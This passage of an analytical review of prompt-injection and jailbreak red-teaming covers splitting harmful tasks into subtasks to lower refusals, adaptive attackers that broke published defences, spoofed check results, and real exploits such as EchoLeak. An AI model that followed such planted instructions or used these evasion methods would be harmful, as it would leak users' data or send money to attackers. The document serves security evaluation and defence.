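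Ahad and colleagues also wrote a simpler check, a set of fixed rules that track where data comes from and where it goes. It provides better evidence because the rules played no part in defining success. They flagged nine of the ten attacks and none of the harmless plans. Both checks need a complete plan to examine, but many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one. For those agents, the check would have to run on the steps so far before each new action.

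### One turn against several

Researchers have found widely varying differences between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, partly because extra turns can help an attacker in several ways and few studies separate them.

Attacks that run over several turns may succeed more often just because they get more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that automated jailbreaks of chatbots succeeded 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% of the time over five turns, and attributes the increase to gradual steering and feedback from the chatbot's replies. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the conversation itself helped. Repeated tries are rarely independent, though, so some of the gain may still come from the steering.

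Extra turns made little difference in *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which describes a model trained to jailbreak an agent that uses tools. The attacker's best success rate on the hardest tasks during training was 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three. Both versions had many tries during training to find good wording, which may explain the small gap. The one-turn attacker settled on messages of about 70 tokens, even though it could write longer ones.

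Splitting a task can also hide its purpose. Isak and Dressman divided two harmful tasks into subtasks and gave the same subtasks to nine models in three ways. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rates were:

- 18.7% with all the subtasks in one prompt;
- 26% with one subtask per turn in the same conversation;
- 37.4% with each subtask in a new session.

Models also refused less often as the subtasks became more separate, which supports the idea that they were less able to recognise the overall goal. But two of the nine models showed no meaningful increase, and two tasks are too few to say how common the effect is. A run counted as a success if a language-model judge gave it at least half the points on a checklist. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that a different threshold would have changed the success rates.

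Kothamasu and colleagues found a much larger effect with a wider range of tasks. They gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, first as single prompts and then split into an average of six subtasks each. They cleared the conversation between subtasks but kept changes to files and databases, so the agent could build on its earlier work. For six of the agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was at most 2.8% with single prompts and between 42.7% and 68.3% with subtasks. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, went from 15.7% to 32.0%.

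Much of this increase came from fewer refusals. The same six agents refused at least 88% of the complete tasks but at most 17% of the divided ones. Dividing a task probably also makes it easier to carry out. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the complete tasks to a small model that had been modified not to refuse, and it finished none of them. Comparing complete and divided tasks therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from hiding the purpose and how much from simplifying the work.

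A longer conversation also lets an attacker invent a history. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed attacks that people had written to make a simulated bank's payment agent send money to the wrong recipient. Fourteen recent models received each attack twice, once as the attacker's last message alone and once as the full sequence of messages. At the three security levels that allowed payments only to approved recipients, forbidden payments went through in 10 of 39,324 runs with the last message alone (0.03%) and 130 of 37,518 runs with the full sequence (0.35%).

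One category of attack accounts for 112 of the 130, and so for most of the apparent 14-fold increase. In nearly all of those, a message imitated the result of a check on the recipient, and the agent behaved as if the check had already happened. Without that category, the counts are 9 and 18, or about 0.02% and 0.05%. Sending only the last message also removes anything the attacker wrote earlier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of missing text. Uchibeke treats the result as a warning against quoting one average for all multi-turn attacks, which seems right.

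In all of these tests, the attacker could send messages to the target directly. Someone who plants text in a document usually can't send a second message or see the agent's answer, so the results apply to indirect injection mainly when the attacker controls several things the agent will read, such as a series of emails or the pages of a website.

### Scoring errors

Some testers infer what an agent did from what it wrote. LAAF, a tool by Atta and colleagues, counts an announcement of compliance as a successful attack. But if the response also contains a phrase that suggests refusal, the tool marks the attack as blocked. An agent that sends a file and then apologises that it can't help with such requests could therefore be counted as safe.

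*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses an even simpler rule and counts an attack as successful if the agent's final response does not refuse. This rule would record a success when the agent misunderstood the request and did nothing harmful, and would miss an attack in which the agent carried out four harmful steps and refused the fifth.

A language-model judge that reads the full record can also miss actions. Uchibeke had two models review the payment runs and compared their verdicts with the record of executed payments. One model recognised 99.1% of the confirmed violations, while the other missed 35.6% (3,356 violations). A red team that relied on the second model would have reported about a third fewer violations and could not have detected the problem from its own results.

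Programs are more reliable, but they detect only what they were written to check for. A program that checks whether the agent emailed a password to the attacker will miss a run in which the agent posted the password on a public page. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing everything that changed during the run with what the user's task required, and by reading some of the runs that the program marked as safe.

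The measured success rate also depends on which event the program counts. At one of Uchibeke's security levels, 79.4% of runs included a request to transfer money, but only 25 of 34,972 sent money to a forbidden recipient. The agent's instructions allowed documented transfers to one approved recipient, and almost all the requests named that recipient. Counting every request as a successful attack would make the agents look almost defenceless. But the low count of forbidden payments does not prove that the other payments were legitimate, because an attacker might have persuaded the agent to pay the approved recipient for no good reason. Uchibeke therefore reports requests, completed payments and forbidden payments separately.

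Red teams also need to count runs that never reach the model separately. A provider's filter rejected 582 of Uchibeke's runs before the prompt reached the model, 538 of them for GPT-6 Astra. Uchibeke counted these as runs with no payment. That is reasonable for a customer who will always have the same filter, but it makes the model itself look more resistant than the test showed.

An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 were often easier to attack, probably because weaker models failed to complete the attacker's task even when hijacked. One of their attacks required GPT-4o to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. The attack never fully succeeded, but the agent often did one of the two.

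The same problem appears in tests by Kothamasu and colleagues. When agents failed to complete a divided task, they were unable to do it in 68% to 97% of cases, depending on the agent, and refused in the rest. Failures from inability offer little reassurance, since the next model may be able to finish the task. Suppose an agent follows 40% of injections but completes the attacker's task in only a quarter of those cases, for an ASR of 10%. If an upgrade raises its completion rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the ASR rises to 36%.

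AgentDojo lets testers check whether an agent can do the attacker's task at all by giving it the task as an ordinary user request, with no injection. If the agent still fails, testers can't tell from that scenario whether it would resist the attack. They can replace the task with one the agent can do, or report how often the agent began to follow the injection separately from how often it finished the task.

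## Testing with attackers that adapt

The main weakness of a static test is that an agent may score zero even though it can carry out an attacker's task, because its developers have already trained it on every attack the testers tried. An adaptive test lets the attacker revise attacks that fail.

### Why a fixed list goes stale

People write attacks that work on the models available at the time. Once the attacks are public, developers can train new models on them and tune filters to catch them, so a falling success rate may only show that models and filters have adapted to those particular attacks. Anthropic made the same point in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis quote: "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

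A fixed list of attacks also can't reveal weaknesses to attacks that aren't on it. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from the same system card. Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in. Tests that used only tool-result injections would probably have shown an improvement.

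Any attack becomes fixed once someone saves and replays it. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked against Qwen3.6-35B and replayed each one once, unchanged, after adding a defence around the model. With three different defences, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections worked again. They treat these rates as a lower bound on what AUTOPI could achieve, since it could not revise the injections.

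### Try, observe, revise, stop

In one AgentDojo scenario, the user asks the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to Alice. The attacker controls a line on the article's web page and wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link.

An automated attacker writes a line, lets the agent work through the task, and checks whether the link went out. If it didn't, the attacker looks at what the agent did instead. For example, the agent may have treated the line as part of the article or identified it as out of place, and these failures call for different revisions. The attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. AUTOPI succeeded in this scenario against Qwen3.6-35B on its seventh attempt.

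Because of the stopping rule, "not broken" only means that the attacker didn't break the scenario within the allowed number of tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated attacker against 32 pairings of a model with a defence or with none. Among the scenarios the attacker broke, the median number of queries before the first success was at least 13 in every pairing. A test that stopped after ten queries would have missed at least half of the successes.

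The attacker may also make fewer attempts than the budget allows. AUTOPI could make 529 attempts on each scenario from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but it averaged only 378 on the scenarios it failed to break, because the model writing the injections declined some of the goals. A test report should therefore give the number of attempts made as well as the number allowed.

### Twelve defences

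Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Ten aim at prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, aim at jailbreaks.

Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful replies. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON use hidden tests. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and flags a possible injection if the agent makes the same tool calls.

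The researchers used four kinds of attacker:

- a program that uses the model's internal gradients to choose which tokens to change;
- a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for attacks that scored well;
- a search program that keeps a pool of promising injections and has a language model rewrite them;
- people in a public contest.

The researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to beat each defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the chosen attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attack to 96% with the search program, which could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five tries on each case. It succeeded in every case against Circuit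 Breakers and StruQ, and in 98% of cases against RPO.

The results for the search program also show how much depends on the model behind the defence. These are shares of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with one try for the fixed attack and up to 800 queries for the search:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
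| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in between 47% and 81% of the scenarios, while the fixed attack's eight results were all zero. Someone who had tested the model with only the fixed attack would have concluded that it needed no defence.

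But on GPT-5 Mini, the attacks did not reach the headline success rate of 90% against any defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that they would with a larger budget, which is plausible but untested. They also conclude that defences based on prompting offer no improvement over an undefended model. This seems too strong, because the search broke 28 percentage points fewer scenarios on GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting than without a defence, well outside the margin of error for 80 scenarios. However, the search program's results vary a lot from run to run, so someone would need to repeat the comparison before relying on it.

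PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with no attack under way, the filter cut the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The attackers had advantages that an outsider would lack. When attacking the filters, the search program received each filter's confidence score, which showed whether a revision had made the text look less suspicious. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defence, and in 95% when it had exact details of how MELON worked.

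The study also left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. Most of the chosen attacks were certain to fail against these defences, because the injected text could not change the plan. The results are therefore strong evidence against defences meant to recognise or resist injected instructions, but they provide little evidence about designs that limit what an injection can affect.

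Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. In one experiment, the attacker could choose which words the model had to print. It learned to repeat a string many times, because models tend to continue a repeated pattern. This earned a high score but did not test the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

### People against the search program

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 entrants, who beat all 40 of its AgentDojo-based challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

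The search program also attempted 29 of the same combinations of scenario, model and defence. It broke 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, while people collectively broke all 29. This comparison favours people because it sets one run of a program against the combined efforts of a crowd. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a combination, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

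The contest is less useful for measuring how much a defence helps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter almost certainly didn't make the agent easier to attack. Each challenge rewarded the shortest working injection, so participants may have resubmitted shorter versions of injections that already worked, and they could reuse what they had learned from the same task without the filter.

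### Four attackers at equal cost

Nasr and colleagues aimed to break defences rather than compare attackers. In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis compared AUTOPI with three other attackers on AgentDojo. The first, PIMiner, builds a library of attack strategies beforehand. The second, Climbing the Hill, is a language model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets. Like AUTOPI, the third, AutoDojo, needs no training and has a language model rewrite injections during the attack.

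One attempt by PIMiner takes about 24 times as much computing as one by AUTOPI, so giving each attacker the same number of attempts would favour PIMiner. Damianakis and Psounis instead gave each attacker the computing that AUTOPI's longest search had used, about 51 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and calculated how many attempts each could make with it. In a separate test with larger budgets for AUTOPI's rivals, they measured technique coverage, the share of technique types listed in PIAtlas that succeeded at least once.

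| Attacker against Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken (attempts allowed) | Techniques covered (attempts allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed attack | 10.4% (1) | 5 of 34 (1) |
| AUTOPI, trying every technique | 42.9% (529) | 31 of 34 (529) |
| AUTOPI, rewriting the fixed attack | 68.2% (601) | 20 of 34 (601) |
| PIMiner | 57.3% (32) | 22 of 34 (100) |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% (41) | 21 of 34 (100) |

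AutoDojo covered 21 techniques but can't attack the hardest of AgentDojo's four environments. Its attacks succeeded in 62.2% of the scenarios in the other three, with 99 attempts at each place where attacker text could appear and five replays. This used about three times its share of the computing.

The fixed attack would have suggested that nine in ten scenarios were safe. The strongest attacker broke more than eight in ten.

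Whether the attackers used equal compute depends on how the researchers count training. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training the Climbing the Hill attacker takes at least 78 GPU-hours, which is more than the allowance. They spread those hours over all the attempts it made in their tests, which left enough compute for 41 attempts per scenario. If a team trained the attacker for this test alone, it would have no compute left for attempts. Downloading the trained attacker would leave enough for 100, and with that many the attacker broke 87.4% of scenarios. PIMiner had a different advantage, because it had built its library by practising on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B itself.

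On the 41 Arena scenarios, the attackers' results were much closer. PIMiner broke 16 with 65 attempts, Climbing the Hill broke 15 with 100, and AUTOPI broke 14 with 529. Differences of one or two scenarios are too small to rank the attackers by.

### A more resistant target

The same attackers rarely succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model. Damianakis and Psounis tested only 97 AgentDojo scenarios and did not give the attacks equal budgets. The fixed attack succeeded in four scenarios (4.1%). Climbing the Hill succeeded in five with 100 attempts, as did PIMiner with 50 attempts at each of up to four injection points. AUTOPI succeeded in six (6.2%) with 529 attempts.

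Damianakis and Psounis correctly report that AUTOPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference was only one or two scenarios. AUTOPI succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 13%.

The low rates are still encouraging, since hundreds of attempts gained very little over a single fixed attack. But small and medium-sized open models wrote all the injections. The test therefore shows that Haiku 5.5 resists attackers like these well, but not how it would do against an attacker as capable as itself.

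### Why success rate and coverage disagree

Suppose an attacker breaks 80 of 100 scenarios, always by claiming to have authority. Its attack success rate is 80%, but it covers only one technique. Another attacker breaks 20 of the scenarios, each with a different technique, so it covers 20 techniques with a success rate of 20%.

The real attackers differed in the same way, but to a lesser degree. More than 99% of the successful attacks in Climbing the Hill included a claim of authority. Training that rewards a program for succeeding does little to move it away from a method that works. In an earlier account of its own red teaming, OpenAI reported that automated attackers either repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

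AUTOPI shows that the difference can come from the search method alone. With 529 attempts, rewriting the fixed attack broke 67.0% of scenarios and covered 20 techniques, whereas a search that tried every technique broke 42.9% and covered 31.

Coverage matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which an agent withstands an attacker limited to class c of techniques. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set that a test includes, then:

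min of R(c) over S ≥ min of R(c) over C

A test that leaves out the class of attack the agent is weakest against will make the agent look stronger than it is. But finding one successful attack in every class doesn't show which class that is, because a technique that worked once adds as much to coverage as one that worked 500 times.

The comparison of 31 against 22 also overstates AUTOPI's lead in coverage. AUTOPI had more attempts than its rivals in that test, and attackers with more successes have more chances to cover a rare technique. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each attacker, AUTOPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AUTOPI also had an advantage because it built its attacks from the same list that the researchers used for scoring. When they measured variety without using that list, PIMiner's successes were as varied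 as AUTOPI's by one measure and more varied by another.

### What coverage leaves out about combinations

AUTOPI specified only one technique per injection, so its coverage of 31 of 34 techniques provides very little evidence about combined attacks. An agent could resist two techniques used separately but follow an injection that combines them, and AUTOPI's search would be unlikely to detect this.

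Testing combinations in the same way would take a lot of computing time. AUTOPI lists 132 narrower forms of the 34 techniques, which make 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three. AUTOPI uses 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, so trying every pair once in each of the 949 scenarios would take nearly 1,400 GPU-hours if no search stopped early. Its longest search took 51 GPU-hours in total.

The rivals combined techniques without anyone asking them to. Their successful injections contained five or six of the narrower forms on average, compared with about two for those from AUTOPI's first pass through the list. Climbing the Hill may have done so well because it combined techniques, because it had extensive training, or both. Nobody ran its injections with single techniques removed, so some of those five or six may have done nothing.

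### Tests by the laboratories

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. During training, it attacked a group of models that were learning to resist it, so it had to keep finding new attacks.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each was allowed, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in attempts. In the 2025 contest, by contrast, people did better than the search program. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI trained GPT-Red with far more computing than most outside researchers could afford, and the 2025 result pooled many people's efforts.

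In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy. Against the real agent, it achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker who can practise on a good copy can make most of the failed attempts where the owner won't see them.

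OpenAI reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a share of attempts, while the 84% is a share of scenarios, so the two aren't comparable. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the figure shows how well the model resists an attacker it was trained against.

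According to a summary by Damianakis and Psounis, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports results for Gemini 3.8 Flash after 150 attempts on each scenario. The model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios that involved tools. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, a form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in only 36%.

A perfect general attacker could never do worse than a restricted one, because it could always use the restricted attacker's technique. This one presumably used too many of its 150 attempts on other approaches. This is good evidence that an adaptive test can miss a serious weakness even with a substantial number of attempts. Google now rewards its automated red team for finding new techniques instead of new wordings.

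Anthropic's adaptive tests also favour the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis say they based their threat model on Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, in which the attacker knows the scenario and may try many times.

### Choosing an attacker

A static set is best for comparing two versions of a system, because both versions face the same text. It also takes few enough resources to run before every release. A high success rate, such as a single fixed attack succeeding in 30% of scenarios, is enough to show a client that the agent has a problem. A low rate is a reason to go on to an adaptive test.

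Fixed attacks are worth keeping even when a red team also uses adaptive ones. SecurityWeek reports that in tests of defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases, so in the other eight adapting did not raise it.

Automated attackers suit clients who have many scenarios to test or want to know how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. The client should ask which model wrote the attacks, whether the attacker had practised on this target or benchmark, and what feedback it received after each failure. For estimating how often a real attacker would succeed, the natural choice is the automated attacker with the highest success rate for the money. To find out which weaknesses exist, the client should use one that tries each class of technique, and ask for a separate success rate for each class.

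Human testers are more useful than automated attackers when the product is unusual, when nobody has written a program that can recognise the harm, or when automated attacks have found nothing. Google uses specialised human teams to look for new attacks on its Workspace products. Testers' skill varies so much that one person's results may mostly reflect their own ability, so it is better to have several people work separately on the scenarios that the automated attacker failed to break.

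Human and automated attackers will both combine techniques if the rules allow it, and keep whatever works. A client who needs to know whether the combination mattered should also ask for a four-cell comparison of the successful attack.

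## Judging which findings are realistic

An attack can work reliably in a careful test and still be no threat to the product that a company actually runs. Seven questions help a reader judge whether a reported finding would carry over:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Could an outsider write to the place where the testers put the text? | The finding concerns dishonest employees and stolen accounts, not strangers |
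| Could an outsider know the task and any details the attack depends on? | The attacker would have to get that information first |
| Could an attacker try that many times? | A real attacker would succeed less often, or somebody would notice |
| Were the product's filters and approval prompts on? | The finding describes the model, and the product may do better |
| Does the product still use the model that the testers attacked? | The success rate is out of date |
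| Did the same attack work again? | The success may have been a fluke |
| Did the agent do something harmful? | The agent only wrote a bad reply, and might not have acted on it |

(Approval prompts ask the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it.)

A "no" to the first question rules out strangers as attackers, however often the attack works. Testing without filters is a less serious problem, because the testers can switch the filters on and send the same text again.

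### The Arena and a perfect score

The injection points in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena were realistic. Dziemian and colleagues put the attacker's text in product reviews, advertisements, code comments and other places where strangers can often write.

The attackers' knowledge was less realistic, because they could see the whole conversation and were told exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. However, the attackers could see only which tools the agent had already used, not the full definitions of its tools.

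The harmful actions always resembled the agent's existing work, such as marking an email as read while sorting an inbox. Attacks with goals unrelated to the task might succeed less often, but Dziemian and colleagues did not test this. The vendors' filters were also off, so customers who keep them on have more protection than the published rates reflect.

The scenarios varied in realism. The coding scenarios, in which 2.51% of attempts succeeded, used copies of real open-source projects and real transcripts. In the tool-use scenarios, where 4.82% succeeded, a language model made up some of the tool results. The 2.51% is therefore probably a better estimate for coding agents than the 4.82% is for tool-use agents. The 2.51% may not apply to email agents, since nobody has run the tool-use scenarios with real transcripts.

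Attack success rates also vary widely between models, which these averages don't show. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time overall, but 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots. Claude Opus 4.5 was also easier to attack through computer use (1.1%) than through other tools (0.6%). The most relevant figure for a company is the one that matches both its model and its kind of agent.

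Nasr and colleagues' search program had a 100% success rate against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program could make hundreds of queries in each scenario, no filter checked the text, and no user had to approve the agent's actions. The result is good evidence that this model can't protect itself from a persistent attacker who can practise on it, but we can't infer much from it about an email assistant with its filters on and an owner who might notice failed attempts.

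### Whether an attack carries over to another model

Published tests often don't cover the model a client uses, so it helps to know how well attacks transfer. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally broken:

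| Attacks that had originally broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks. This is plausible, but the choice of scenarios may explain part of the pattern. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, presumably the easiest ones, so the 44 attacks that broke it come from scenarios in which other models were probably easy to break too.

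Those 44 attacks make up less than 2% of the set, but at least half of them worked again on Opus 4.5, so they account for roughly a third or more of the attacks that worked on it. Without them, Opus 4.5 would have looked considerably safer. An average transfer rate therefore depends heavily on where the attacks came from.

The Arena's organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. A red team that reuses these attacks on one of those closed models will probably get a success rate close to zero, because the organisers picked attacks that had failed there. That result would not be evidence that the model is safe.

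Some attacks also worked across tasks. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All of them presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, which seems to combine scenario framing with structural spoofing, though Dziemian and colleagues did not test the two separately. The participant had to know which action to ask for, but apparently little else about each task. This weakens the objection that the Arena's attackers succeeded only because they could read the conversation.

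### Flaws in real products

In 2025, the security company Aim Security reported that an outsider could get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to leak a company's data by emailing an employee. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* explains that the email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a business question. Copilot then retrieved the email along with other relevant material and followed the instructions in it, without the employee having to click on anything.

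EchoLeak does much better on the realism questions than most laboratory results. Anyone can send an email, the product was on sale, and Microsoft's injection filter was on. The attacker got past that filter with ordinary prose, written as if to a person instead of an AI. Damianakis and Psounis classify the attack as a combination of instruction manipulation and social engineering, with no obfuscation.

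There is less evidence of actual harm. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It classified the flaw as critical and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything, as SecurityWeek also reports.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, attributes EchoLeak to Copilot's access rather than to the attack's wording. Copilot could read private data, read text from strangers, and send data out. Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, and expects the same problem wherever a system has all three kinds of access. This seems right. The wording had to get past the filter, but if Copilot had lacked any one of these kinds of access, no wording could have leaked the data.

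Another 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-53773, affected GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. An attacker could run commands on the programmer's computer by putting an instruction in a source-code comment. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the instruction was plain text. A documented variant used invisible Unicode characters, which could hide the instruction from a programmer reading the file, but the attack did not depend on this encoding. The serious harm came from the assistant's access to the computer.

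Approval settings can change how serious a flaw is. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking. The attacker first needed the user to install a malicious extension, which is a real obstacle. The extension could then forge a click, so the attack needed neither persuasive wording nor an encoding.

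Only one of the thirteen disclosed attacks that Damianakis and Psounis examined used obfuscation, or two if documented variants count. Entrants in LLMail-Inject used it in 69% of their emails. This may be because researchers who want to prove that a flaw exists can stop at the first wording that works. The thirteen cases are a small and selective sample, but they suggest that a red team should try plain text on a live product before it spends much time on encodings.

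### Planted instructions on the open web

Disclosed flaws show what an attacker could do, but not how many people are trying. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched an October 2025 archive of 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. They found 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and added 3,312 from two other sources. Most had little to do with crime:

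| Aim | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Asking for random numbers instead of a summary |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Forbidding an AI to reuse a profile |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Telling the model to drop its task, for no obvious purpose |
| Promoting something | 1,521 | Asking for a positive review |
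| Stealing data | 13 | Asking for the system prompt |

(Some injections have more than one aim.)

Many of these look like attempts by website owners to keep AI systems away from their content. Site operators planted about 81% of the archived injections, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for under 2%. The archive also contained 48 attempts to promote a job candidate, similar to the hidden line in David C's example CV.

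Many of the injections combined techniques, but only in simple ways. Nearly all contained an instruction to abandon the current task, and 43% added language typical of jailbreaks. About 87% were invisible to human visitors, usually because they were in a part of the page that browsers don't display, which is a method of delivery rather than an encoding.

The study can't show how common encoded injections are. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 plain phrases and then checked the matches, so they would have missed instructions encoded in Base64. They warn that they may also have missed injections in other languages, and they call their count a lower bound.

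Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether 100 of the injections work by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 50 of 1,200 runs (4.2%), and closed commercial models in 5 of 800 (0.6%). Across all models, the rate was 3.9% when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1% when it arrived as HTML, the code that defines a web page. They suggest that HTML lets the model detect that the page's author had hidden the text. If so, a product that strips pages to plain text could be easier to attack than a test of its model would suggest.

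A low success rate didn't always mean that models resisted the injection. When given the complete server response, including the HTML and other technical information, models followed the injection only 0.2% of the time, but about a quarter of all runs with that input failed, mostly because it was too long. The test also measured only bad summaries, and a model that writes random numbers when asked for a summary might still refuse to send somebody's password to a stranger.

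### Signs of criminal use

Google searched web archives for prompt injections and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a small number of attempts to steal data, most of them unsophisticated. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The 32% increase is hard to interpret because Google doesn't give the counts behind it. A rise from 25 to 33 would be 32%, and so would a rise from 25,000 to 33,000. The monthly archives also vary from 2 to 3 billion pages, so a larger archive could account for some of the increase unless Google adjusted for size. The increase is some evidence of growing interest, but very weak evidence about the size of the threat.

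The most elaborate combined attack in these reports is a web page that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported in December 2025. The page advertised glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to get an AI system to approve the advertisement. Its author used hidden text, invisible characters, lookalike letters and Base64, among other techniques.

This was closer to 24 tries on one page than to a single attack with 24 parts, since the author needed only one of them to work. The page decoded some of the Base64 text in the browser after loading. This helped hide the text from a scanner that checked the original code, while an agent that read the finished page could receive it as plain text, with no need to decode it.

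But Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case of an attack like this fooling a deployed advertisement checker. It also reports that the instructions it saw in the wild relied mainly on social engineering, such as posing as a security update or a compliance test. The page is good evidence that somebody is willing to combine encodings with other techniques, but not that doing so works.

Other companies have found attempts to make money. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten planted instructions on live websites, including attempts to commit financial fraud and to steal the keys that programs use to access online services. Forcepoint found them by searching for stock phrases, a method that would also tend to miss encoded text. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company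 Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The following month, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

Together these reports are good evidence that people other than researchers are interested in prompt injection, but much weaker evidence of losses. A hidden payment request on a web page shows that someone wanted an agent to pay, but the attacker gets money only if an agent visits the page, follows the request, has access to money and gets past any approval prompt.

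### When file size mattered more than wording

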